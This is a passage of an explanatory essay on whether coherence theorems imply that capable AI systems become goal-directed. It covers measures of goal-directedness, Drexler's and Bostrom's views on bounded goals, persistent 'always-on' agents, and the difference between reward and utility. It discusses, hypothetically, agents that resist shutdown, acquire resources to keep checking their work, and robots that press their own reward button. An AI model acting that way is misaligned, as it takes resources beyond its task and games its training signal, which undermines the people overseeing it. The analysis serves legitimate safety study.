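A critic of Shah's post objected that his argument is weaker when we know a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that never arise. Shah agreed that maximising expected utility is not vacuous in that case. But some kinds of counterfactual knowledge don't help, because Shah's recipe produces a utility function even from a complete policy, which specifies what the system would do after every possible history, including those that never happen.

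It helps to know what the agent would do if the same outcomes were available by other means. Suppose a robot presses the left of two buttons, which opens a door. We then swap the wires while the robot watches, and it presses the right button. A utility function that is higher when the door is open explains both presses, but one that is higher when the robot presses the left button explains only the first. Shah's recipe can still produce a utility function that fits both presses, but only by treating "the door opens under the old wiring" and "the door opens under the new wiring" as unrelated outcomes.

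The critic also pointed out that resources are limited everywhere. Even a bacterium searching for food has to use its energy efficiently, so coherence theorems should yield falsifiable predictions about it. Shah accepted this for any particular system, because it is usually obvious what the scarce resource is. He was objecting to the abstract argument that goes from "this system is intelligent" to "this system is dangerous" without any such details. The bacterium example doesn't support that argument, because it relies on the bacterium's need for food, and the argument leaves out details of that kind.

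### Which description is shorter

Ronny Fernandez, who linked goal-directedness to how useful it is to model an agent as a maximiser, also proposes a more precise version: a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling it as a maximiser. A robot that only twitches doesn't meet this definition. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot just as well as a much longer one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that maximises a utility function made to fit the twitches.

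Shah's utility function is suspicious because we must write down the policy before we can write down the function, so "it maximises U" is always a longer description than the policy itself. By contrast, "it tries to win" describes a chess program in far fewer words than a list of its moves.

Switching programming languages changes a program's length by at most a fixed constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. Fernandez finds this reassuring. The constant hardly matters for a complex system, but for something as simple as a thermostat it could determine the answer.

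Shah was more worried about a looser version of the idea, in which a system is goal-directed if *our* best way of predicting it is to assume that it has a goal. He wrote that many people have no better model of their laptop than that it wants something, but they needn't fear that it will take over the world. If we treat something as pursuing a goal only because we don't understand it, we shouldn't expect that model to hold in new situations. Precise predictions that come true in such situations are much better evidence that the system is goal-directed.

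A co-author of the paper by Leike and colleagues argued that a table listing an arbitrary action for every possible history couldn't exist. An agent that sees one of two signals and takes one of two actions at each step could face about 10⁹⁰ different histories by step 150, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real agent must therefore work in some more compact way, and the co-author thought this favours goals. Shah replied that his twitching robot is compact too.

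### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict a thing either from its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function that it tries to maximise. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible devices, and M_g the same for many possible agents. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

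P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The scores below are negative log probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Verdict |
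|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The difference of about 7 for the triangle that goes straight to its balloon means odds of more than 900 to 1. The slow triangle still counts as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach, so even a clumsy route there would be unlikely without a goal. Shah's twitching robot would probably score like the random triangle, whose movements neither explanation predicts well.

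These verdicts depend on which goals the experimenters allow, and the only goals in the test are the four balloons. If "run in circles" were also a goal, the circling triangle might be an agent, and if any function of the history could be a goal, every device would have an agent that matches it. In a more general version of the test, Orseau and colleagues give shorter descriptions more weight, and they warn that everything may look like an agent if devices are penalised for computing time but agents are not penalised for planning. They suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals, with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ) for a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe. This is sensible, but it makes the answer depend partly on the size of the penalty.

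A shorter description doesn't always reveal how a system works. The network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo reacts only to the current board position, without searching ahead. The network still counts as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a given utility function predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. For each level of expected utility that the agent could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent everything from a hopeless pursuer of the goal to a perfect one, while assuming as little else as possible. The measure, called MEG, uses whichever of them best predicts the agent's actual policy π:

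MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over those most random policies, the sum runs over the agent's decisions D, and n is the number of options in each decision.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The expected log probability of its predictions is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing at random gives log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG with respect to getting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

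A constant utility function has a MEG of zero for every agent. Every policy has the same expected utility under it, so the most random policy picks each action with equal probability and predicts the agent's behaviour no better than chance. The constant function therefore provides no evidence of a goal, even though it makes any behaviour optimal. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the MEG, just as it doesn't change the preferences the function represents in the VNM theorem.

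Shah's utility function gets the highest possible score, because it predicts every action perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. It would therefore be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text that it writes. Their remedy is to let the utility function depend only on variables that exclude the actions. Applying the formula to the woman with the apple shows how much the choice of variable matters:

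| Utility depends on | MEG |
|---|---|
| Nothing (constant) | 0 |
| Which fruit she ends with | 0.69 |
| How much money she has left | 1.39 |
| Whether she follows her policy | 1.39 |

Wanting to end with the apple explains why she swaps back on Tuesday but not why she swapped on Monday, so that goal gets half the maximum score. Money gets a score of 1.39 even though she always loses as much as she can, because under the formula reliably minimising a quantity counts as just as goal-directed as reliably maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such scores could be given a minus sign, which would make her score for money −1.39.

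They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the MEG of an optimal agent with respect to that target fell. Many more policies do well when the target is easy to hit, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. Another limitation is that MEG covers only the situations the agent actually gets into, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first step takes them to different parts of the world.

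Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead use a ratio. They take the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, and divide it by the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. In the three-city example, the policy of going to Berkeley from everywhere has a probability of 1/3 under random rewards on cities (counting only exactly optimal policies) and 1/27 under random policies, so its ratio is 9. Staying put everywhere has a ratio of zero. Xu and Rivera also trained a classifier on thousands of random ten-state worlds. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which was less often for policies that pursued a reward.

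### Newer measures and a dissent

All of these measures can confuse a lack of motivation with a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a paper that Shah co-wrote, try to separate the two. They define

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of the agent's abilities − random score).

Suppose a model builds towers that average 17 cm, random building averages 15 cm, and the model could reach 18 cm if it used all its skills. Its GD is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. If every tower were worth the same, the formula would give 0/0, as the formula for the Zen monk's beliefs does, whereas MEG would be zero.

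Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could do by testing it on parts of the task. In one task, the model can measure blocks with a noisy ruler any number of times before building the tallest tower it can. Most models estimated a block's height fairly well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower, often because they stopped measuring too soon. Most of the models tested in the spring of 2025 were not fully goal-directed, and encouraging prompts helped only a little. The best current models are far more capable than those, so the method will stay useful for longer than the scores.

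In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples resemble Drexler's agents. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that wants cheese. In another example, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. But in both cases every action leads to the same utility, so MEG is zero. They object that zero is also the highest possible score in the maze without cheese. That is true, but it only means that nobody can learn what a mouse wants from a choice that makes no difference.

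Their problem of granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it want cheese that it could eat only tomorrow? Each answer divides the outcomes differently, as Maurice did with staying at home, and each may give a different score. They conclude that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but observers who choose the same variables will get the same score, because the mouse's behaviour then determines it.

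Experiments can also narrow the choice by offering the same outcome in new ways, for instance by moving the cheese or replacing it with other food. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with language models. It first tests what the agent can do, then changes the environment in controlled ways and adds tasks with several goals. It also probes the model's internal representations, which provide evidence about its goals that doesn't come from its choices.

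## Open worlds, lasting change and distant outcomes

After naming his three trivial agents, Drexler adds that even a non-trivial VNM-rational system need not act in an open world, accumulate changes of state over time, or pursue outcomes beyond "the completion of an immediate, atomic task". He doesn't define these phrases, but his cross-references show roughly what he means.

An agent acts in an open world if its actions can affect things that nobody listed in advance. A chess program can have VNM preferences without acting in an open world. It can value a win at 1, a draw at ½ and a loss at 0, and rank every gamble over the three by expected utility. But its only actions are legal moves, and its model of the world is a board with 64 squares, so bribing its opponent isn't among the options it evaluates. To conclude from the axioms that a machine would offer bribes, we also have to assume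 that it can take actions with effects outside the board, and that it knows enough to see how they would help it win.

The program's narrow goal does not by itself limit its actions to the board. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky saying, around 1990, that an agent whose only goal was to play the best possible chess could have a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler would instead close the system's world by design. For systems that answer questions, he suggests using fixed copies with no memory and giving each only the information its problem requires. This limits only what the system does directly, because its answers still reach the world through whoever reads them.

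An agent accumulates changes of state if earlier episodes leave something in it, such as a memory or an adjusted parameter, that alters what it does later. Drexler imagines a drug that stops a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories. We would still call her intelligent, and she can still satisfy the axioms, because they apply to how she ranks lotteries now. He says that separating competence from learning in this way is standard practice in AI. Each released version of a system can be fixed software, while developers pool the experience of many copies to train the next version. An agent that changes as it goes along also needs a store that persists from one choice to the next and a rule for how the store's contents affect its actions.

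An agent with VNM preferences may even need less memory than one without them. Under Thornley's policy, an agent with gaps in its preferences never takes anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it must remember what it turned down. An agent that ranks every item by the same utility function, and values money, can choose by comparing only what it holds with what is on offer. No series of swaps will leave it with the item it started with and less money.

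An agent pursues outcomes beyond its task if it ranks two histories differently even though they are identical up to the moment the task ends. Drexler's example of an agent without such preferences is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it. If h is a whole history and h_T is the part up to the end of the task, an agent of this kind has a utility function of the form

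u(h) = v(h_T).

Ranking lotteries by the expected value of u satisfies all four axioms, whatever v is. To conclude that the agent cares about anything after T, we have to assume that u also depends on what happens then.

Once the task ends, every continuation has the same utility, so this agent becomes Drexler's indifferent agent. It has no reason to stay on or to switch itself off, so what it does next depends on how it breaks ties. During the task, it is also indifferent to any damage that will appear only afterwards, so it may cause distant outcomes without pursuing them.

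### One ranking at one moment

The VNM theorem is static. It derives one utility function from one ranking of lotteries, without recording earlier choices or assuming that the agent will still exist tomorrow. Time can appear only inside the outcomes, as in "a holiday next June". Jacob Marschak also described von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games as static, calling it a "New Approach to Static Economics" in the title of an article. They recommended the article to economists in a preface dated September 1946.

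Consistency over time is therefore a separate assumption. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who illustrates why, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the same example. The man minds pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain he will feel on a *future* Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds it as much as anyone. Suppose he expects a headache on Wednesday and a trader offers to swap it for agony on Tuesday.

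| | Agony on Tuesday | Headache on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| His utility on Monday | 0 | −1 |
| His utility on Tuesday morning | −100 | −1 |

On Monday he pays a penny to exchange the headache for the agony, and on Tuesday morning he pays another penny to change back. He is twopence poorer and has the headache he started with. Yet his ranking obeys all four axioms on each day, because no axiom compares Monday's ranking with Tuesday's. If he had foreseen his change of mind, he would have kept his money, but his preferences would still have reversed overnight.

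Bostrom declines to say whether this man is irrational, but points out that the man could still be superb at predicting and planning, and therefore very intelligent. To exclude him, we must assume that he ranks his options the same way on both days. Money-pump arguments make the same assumption when they hold an agent's preferences fixed from the first offer to the last.

Economists who study choices over time add axioms of their own. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans introduced stationarity, which requires that postponing two options by the same period never reverses their ranking. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30 days. These preferences violate stationarity but not the VNM axioms, because the four payments are four different outcomes, and utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit them.

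In the VNM theory only the final probabilities count, so it makes no difference when someone learns the result of a lottery. But a woman with a 10% chance of having inherited a disease may care a great deal whether she finds out this week or in ten years. David Kreps and Evan Porteus modelled such preferences with "temporal lotteries", which can differ in when the uncertainty ends even if the final probabilities are the same. A defender of the VNM theory could instead count the ten years of worry as part of the outcome.

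### Bounded goals and high intelligence

Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that a very intelligent agent need not outgrow small tasks. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

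Bostrom meant the orthogonality thesis as a warning that a superintelligence need not be wise or kind, and might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Drexler accepts this and points out that "translate this sentence" is also a goal. If almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so can a goal of limited scope and duration.

That follows as a claim about what is possible. But Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it is easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, and it would be surprising if bounded goals were an exception. The thesis also provides no evidence that bounded goals are common.

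Drexler makes a separate argument from how work divides into tasks. Building a translation service, running it, consulting its users, checking its quality and installing upgrades are all different tasks, and somebody wants each one finished without undue cost or delay. He finds it difficult to name a bounded human goal that some other arrangement would serve better. This is plausible, but it covers only customers whose goals are bounded. It doesn't cover a company that wants as much profit as it can get every year, and Drexler himself warns of enormous risks if autonomous corporations pursue profit without constraint.

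Bostrom and Drexler agree more than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom argues that agents will try to preserve themselves if they have a final goal that "extends some way into the future", and Drexler relies on the same condition when he says that a translation system falls outside the argument. They disagree mainly about whether a bounded goal is enough to keep an agent's behaviour bounded.

### From 0.99 to 0.999

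Bostrom's test case is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, and the agent has made its paperclips and is 99% sure they all meet the specification. It can now inspect them and replace any that are faulty. Each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure, so the first raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. The next raises it to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. If inspecting has no downside for the agent, it never stops. If it needs more equipment to continue, it has a reason to acquire it.

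The axioms can require this. If the agent prefers success to failure, independence requires it to prefer a 99.9% chance of success to a 99% chance, other things being equal. If it treats the two as equally good, no utility function fits its preferences. So a sensible worker that stops at "good enough" either loses something it values by continuing or violates the axioms. This is awkward for Drexler, because VNM rationality is a nontrivial constraint here and pushes the agent towards endless work.

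*Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter from Bostrom's later book, says that a similar agent always gains from becoming more certain that it has made its paperclips. This is a little loose, because an agent that values paperclips, and not certainty about them, gains nothing from an inspection unless it can act on the result. Taking away its spare wire could therefore stop the inspections, but only if it had no way to get more.

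A penalty that the agent cares about restrains it more reliably. The table gives the penalty for each inspection on the same scale as the utility of success.

| Cost of each inspection | Inspections | Final probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 4 | 0.999999 |
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 1 |

Even a tiny penalty on each inspection stops the agent quickly, because each inspection gains only a tenth as much as the one before. But the penalty has to cover everything people want the agent to spare. If it counts wire but not electricity, the agent will look for inspections that use electricity. The penalty per inspection may also shrink as the agent gets better at its work, and then it will inspect more.

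Discounting the future is not a substitute for assigning disutility to an action. Bostrom makes this point about an agent that sends out probes to gather resources, and it also applies to the paperclips. If the agent discounts next year by nine-tenths, an inspection next year has a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the disutility, so the comparison between them does not change.

A deadline helps only partly. If the goal is to have 32 good paperclips at noon, the agent has no reason to inspect them after noon, because nothing it does then can affect its success. Until then, it will fit in as many inspections as it can. If each inspection takes ten minutes, it can do six in the last hour, or six hundred if it acquires a hundred machines. The deadline limits how long the agent has a reason to inspect, but not how many resources it uses in that time. It also gives the agent no reason to stop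 at noon, since the agent values everything equally from then on.

"As soon as possible" is not a deadline in this sense. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and argues that hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. This argument holds until the milk arrives. After that, there is still a small chance that the agent delivered the wrong carton, and its goal sets no limit on how long it can spend checking.

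People usually stop checking their work because they have other things to do. An agent can have such reasons too. If it has to make 32 paperclips every day, spending the night inspecting today's batch may leave it with less wire for tomorrow's. But this gives it a reason to stop only while its goals compete for resources. An agent with plenty of resources can keep inspecting today's paperclips and still make tomorrow's.

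Drexler says that, in a bounded task, pursuing longer-term subgoals "would waste resources", but using up a resource is a waste only for an agent that would rather keep it. Elsewhere in his report, he writes that strong optimisation reduces risk when the objective is bounded in space, time and scope *and* the agent is penalised for both the resources it uses and its side effects. Under those conditions he seems right, and a more capable agent would finish its task with fewer resources and side effects. Without the penalties, Bostrom is right even about an agent asked to make 32 paperclips. Drexler calls these conditions natural for AI services. Customers do have reason to penalise resource use, since they pay for it, but they have less reason to penalise side effects that fall on other people.

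### What computer systems do by default

Drexler's sentence about VNM-rational systems also contains the empirical claim that computational systems do not "necessarily (or even by default)" act in an open world or do the other things on his list. A chess program proves that they don't necessarily do so, but what they do by default depends on what people build. He considers continuous existence and action in the world optional for AI systems, whereas organisms need both to survive.

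He returned to his report in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and thought that language models supported his views in some ways. They had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it, and persistent memory was still optional. But he didn't find this reassuring, because a model that can play many characters can also play a dangerous one, whatever the theory of rational choice requires. He had also come to think that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

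In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) gives a new argument for the claim about defaults. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival and reproduction, whereas developers adjust a model's parameters to make it better at tasks, not to help it survive. Drexler concludes that current systems show "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role.

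The title is stronger than the text. Drexler accepts that AI systems can act in goal-directed and even self-preserving ways, for example by imitating the people in their training data. In a footnote, he calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular conditions and design choices. In January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version, he denies claiming that AI systems cannot be goal-directed and adds that "they can and do" behave that way. He also changed his description of what might lead to drives such as self-preservation, from "some selective pressures" in November to "some deployment patterns" in January, which puts more weight on how people use a finished model.

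The revised essay also argues that the burden of proof is uneven, because Drexler's opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he has to show only that some capable systems can be built to stay bounded. That is fair if the dispute is about what *must* happen. It doesn't settle what happens by default, because we can't infer from a few safe designs which designs most people will choose. His opponents' case would also hold if many people built dangerous agents, even if some capable systems stayed bounded.

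By late 2026 companies were explaining how to build agents that work for long periods. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from the maker of the Claude models, describes agents that keep track of their work across sessions and act without direct supervision. Such an agent is asleep most of the time. A message, scheduled task or other event wakes it, and it does its work, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep, in a cycle that repeats indefinitely.

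According to Anthropic, these agents run on the same core loop as other agents. They differ in five components around it: an inbox for events, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. These supply much of what Drexler's list leaves out. The agent receives events from outside and sends its work back out, so it acts in a fairly open world. Memory carries changes of state from one run to the next. Timers let the agent return to a job long after a run has ended, though how far ahead it looks still depends on the job. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, also covers agents whose tasks take days or weeks, and distinguishes what the agent keeps from what the model receives as input.

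This fits Drexler's word "optional" well, since engineers have to add each component. Whether it also fits "by default" depends on what counts as the system. A model on its own still runs only when someone calls it, but a customer who buys an always-on agent gets the model and the components together.

The default is also easy to change. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) reports that most harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent, are reactive. The agent works until its task is done, then stops until the next request. Headlong, an open-source harness that the institute built with MIT, keeps the agent running continuously. The agent generates thoughts about whatever it finds interesting and treats a message from a person as one more observation. The harness's core is less than 10,000 lines of code. In the same month, Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent*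 (2026) relayed a report by Wired that OpenAI was testing a similar mode for its coding agent, Codex, in which it would create follow-up tasks for itself and keep working until someone put it to sleep.

Agents are also getting cheaper to run. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and 40% less on ordinary work. It also says that customers have begun asking how to build always-on agents into their own products. Drexler's claim about defaults still describes a bare model well, but it describes fewer and fewer of the products that people build from one.

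For these agents, consistency over time is a practical problem. Suppose an agent buys a spare part on Monday for a repair due on Friday, but its saved notes record the purchase without the reason. On Tuesday, relying on those notes, it finds a part with no apparent use and sells it at a loss. Its choices on each day could follow from a ranking that obeys all four axioms, and the loss would be due to the incomplete notes.

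## Why utility is not reward

Drexler also says that a VNM-rational system need not seek reward. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI, reward is a number that scores how well a system did, and an algorithm adjusts the system to do more of whatever earned high numbers. Utility represents what an agent prefers, which may or may not include getting reward during training. The two are easy to confuse because people describe agents as maximising both.

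Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot has cleaned the floor. The table gives two utility functions the robot might end up with.

| Outcome | Utility for a floor-lover | Utility for a button-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, button pressed | 1 | 1 |
| Clean floor, button not pressed | 1 | 0 |
| Dirty floor, button pressed | 0 | 1 |
| Dirty floor, button not pressed | 0 | 0 |

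If each robot ranks all lotteries over the four outcomes by expected utility, both satisfy the VNM axioms. They behave identically as long as cleaning the floor is the only way to get the button pressed. If the trainer goes home and leaves each robot time to sweep or to press the button itself, but not both, the robot that wants a clean floor sweeps and the one that wants the button pressed presses it. The axioms also allow a robot that prefers the button not to be pressed.

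### From a ranking to a sum of rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of some reward signal. This "reward hypothesis" is about whether rewards can express a goal, so it could be true even if no agent wanted reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly what this hypothesis requires of an agent's preferences in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022).

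In this setting, the agent receives an observation and takes an action at each step. This pair is called a transition, and a history is a finite sequence of transitions. The agent ranks all lotteries over histories, including histories that its environment could never produce. It ranks one policy at least as high as another if, from some step onwards, it always ranks the histories that the first policy leads to at least as high as those that the second leads to.

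If the ranking satisfies the VNM axioms, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for a transition as the change in utility. If a history's utility goes from 0 to 3, then to 2, then to 6, the rewards are 3, −1 and 4, which add up to 6. This always works, but the reward for a transition can depend on everything that came before it. Bowling and colleagues want a reward that depends only on the latest transition, so that nobody has to remember the whole past to compute it.

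For that they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery A with the transition t placed in front of every history. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each t, such that for all lotteries A and B

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

This is easier to read in utilities, where it becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

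Putting t first may shrink or remove the difference between A and B, but may never enlarge or reverse it. If γ(t) is 1 and the agent has an equal chance of two histories, it doesn't mind which of them t delays.

The sum of rewards follows in two steps. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. If B is the empty history, the equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Applying this repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

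u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy the four VNM axioms and the fifth axiom, and they provide a version of the proof checked in the proof assistant Lean. If γ is always 0.9, each reward counts for a tenth less than it would have one step earlier. If γ(t) is 0, nothing after t matters, as when a game ends.

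Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior an agent prefers. Suppose a courier robot gets a reward of −1 for each minute a delivery takes, with no discounting. A two-minute route totals −2 and a five-minute route totals −5, so the robot prefers the faster route. If we add 2 to the reward for each minute, the totals become 2 and 5, and the robot prefers the slower one.

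Drexler's indifferent agent passes the new test too. Both sides of the equation are always zero for it, so any γ will do, and its reward for every transition is zero. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the discounts from an agent's preferences, which uses

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

If one biscuit has a utility of 2 and two in a row have a utility of 3, the discount factor γ is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. For the indifferent agent, the same calculation gives 0/0, so its utilities don't determine γ.

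### Preferences that break the fifth axiom

Consider a woman who can have fish or pasta at lunch and again at dinner, and who only wants the two meals to differ.

| Lunch | Dinner | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | Fish | 0 |
| Fish | Pasta | 1 |
| Pasta | Fish | 1 |
| Pasta | Pasta | 0 |

She can rank every lottery over these histories by expected utility, so she can satisfy all four VNM axioms. But under the fifth axiom, lunch can't reverse her preference between two dinners. She prefers pasta after fish, so she would have to prefer a dinner of pasta on its own. She also prefers fish after pasta, which would require the opposite. No reward for individual dishes fits her preferences. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure but mention only one of the two first actions. The contradiction requires both, because a reward of 1 for pasta would fit the preferences of someone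 who always had fish for lunch.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already noted that the VNM axioms allow an agent's past to reverse its preferences about the future. Their memorylessness axiom rules this out by requiring the agent to rank two lotteries the same way whatever shared past precedes them. Its preferences can then be specified with far fewer numbers. With four possible transitions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories of ten steps. Under the VNM axioms alone, each history needs its own utility, whereas a memoryless agent needs only eight numbers, a reward and a multiplier for each transition.

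Memorylessness is equivalent to Bowling and colleagues' own axiom only if γ(t) is above zero, but they claim the equivalence also holds when γ(t) is zero. When γ(t) is zero, the transition ends the game and the agent no longer cares what follows, even if it would have ranked the same continuations before the transition.

We can also express the diner's preferences as a sum of rewards by describing her meals differently. If what she observes at dinner includes what she had for lunch, "pasta after fish" can have a reward of 1 and "pasta after pasta" a reward of 0. Maurice did the same when he split staying at home into two options, and the drawback is the same. If each observation records the whole past, any preferences that satisfy the VNM axioms can be written as a sum of rewards, so the fifth axiom rules nothing out until someone specifies what the agent observes.

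Some familiar goals already violate the VNM axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest expected earnings among plans whose expected safety margin is not negative. Plan C earns nothing and has a safety margin of 1.

| Plan | Earnings | Safety margin | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

The company ranks A above B but reverses the ranking when it mixes each with C, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that the hypothesis does not cover goals with constraints of this kind.

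They also discuss an agent that dislikes variance, and blame the fifth axiom for the trouble. But such an agent can also violate independence. Suppose it values a gamble at its mean minus three times its variance. It prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1. If we mix each option 50/50 with a sure 1, the first becomes a coin toss between 2 and 1, worth 1.5 − 3·0.25 = 0.75, while the second is still worth 1, so the agent's preference reverses.

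Engineers have other ways to specify a goal. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them and finds none that can both express everything the others can and be easily optimised with current methods.

An agent need not want reward, even when a reward function fits its preferences perfectly. An observer could calculate the rewards for someone who satisfies all five axioms without her ever receiving or hearing of them. Bowling and colleagues also cover the case in which a designer has the preferences and a separate agent receives the rewards. In that case, their theorem gives the conditions under which rewards can express what the designer wants, but it does not establish what the agent will want after training.

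### The training algorithm and the trained system

In section 18 of his report, Drexler distinguishes reinforcement learning systems from the agents they train. A learning system runs agents, records what happens and produces improved versions of them. It doesn't seek the rewards it assigns, and it uses resources to run the agents that collect them. Its product need not be an agent. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train the part of a vision network that selects where to look, and to design other neural networks.

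Rewards often make poor utilities, too. Drexler gives the example of a DeepMind system that learned many Atari games. The games score differently, so the researchers couldn't just add up the scores and had to keep adjusting them to make useful training signals. Trainers also add rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up the broom, that they don't value for their own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy say in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Such a reward function misstates even the designer's preferences.

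Drexler doesn't conclude that reinforcement learning is safe. He imagines a system with internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. That system would be dangerous whether it wanted money, reward or neither, because it might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) goes further, predicting that reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents that care mainly about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, as the button-lover does.

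His reason is how the algorithms use the number. In one of the simplest, REINFORCE, each parameter θ changes by

α × R × (the derivative of log π(a) with respect to θ),

where R is the reward, π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a robot sweeps with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), θ starts at 0, and α is 1. After it sweeps once and gets a reward of 1, its chance of sweeping rises from 50% to 62%. After a second time it is 71%. The reward has changed the robot's habits, but nothing in the robot represents reward.

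Turner applies this to an AI whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the AI to do so, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. If the AI later discovers the button, it has no history of acting for the button's sake. An AI that cares about tidiness may even avoid pressing it, because that would train the AI to care about the button instead.

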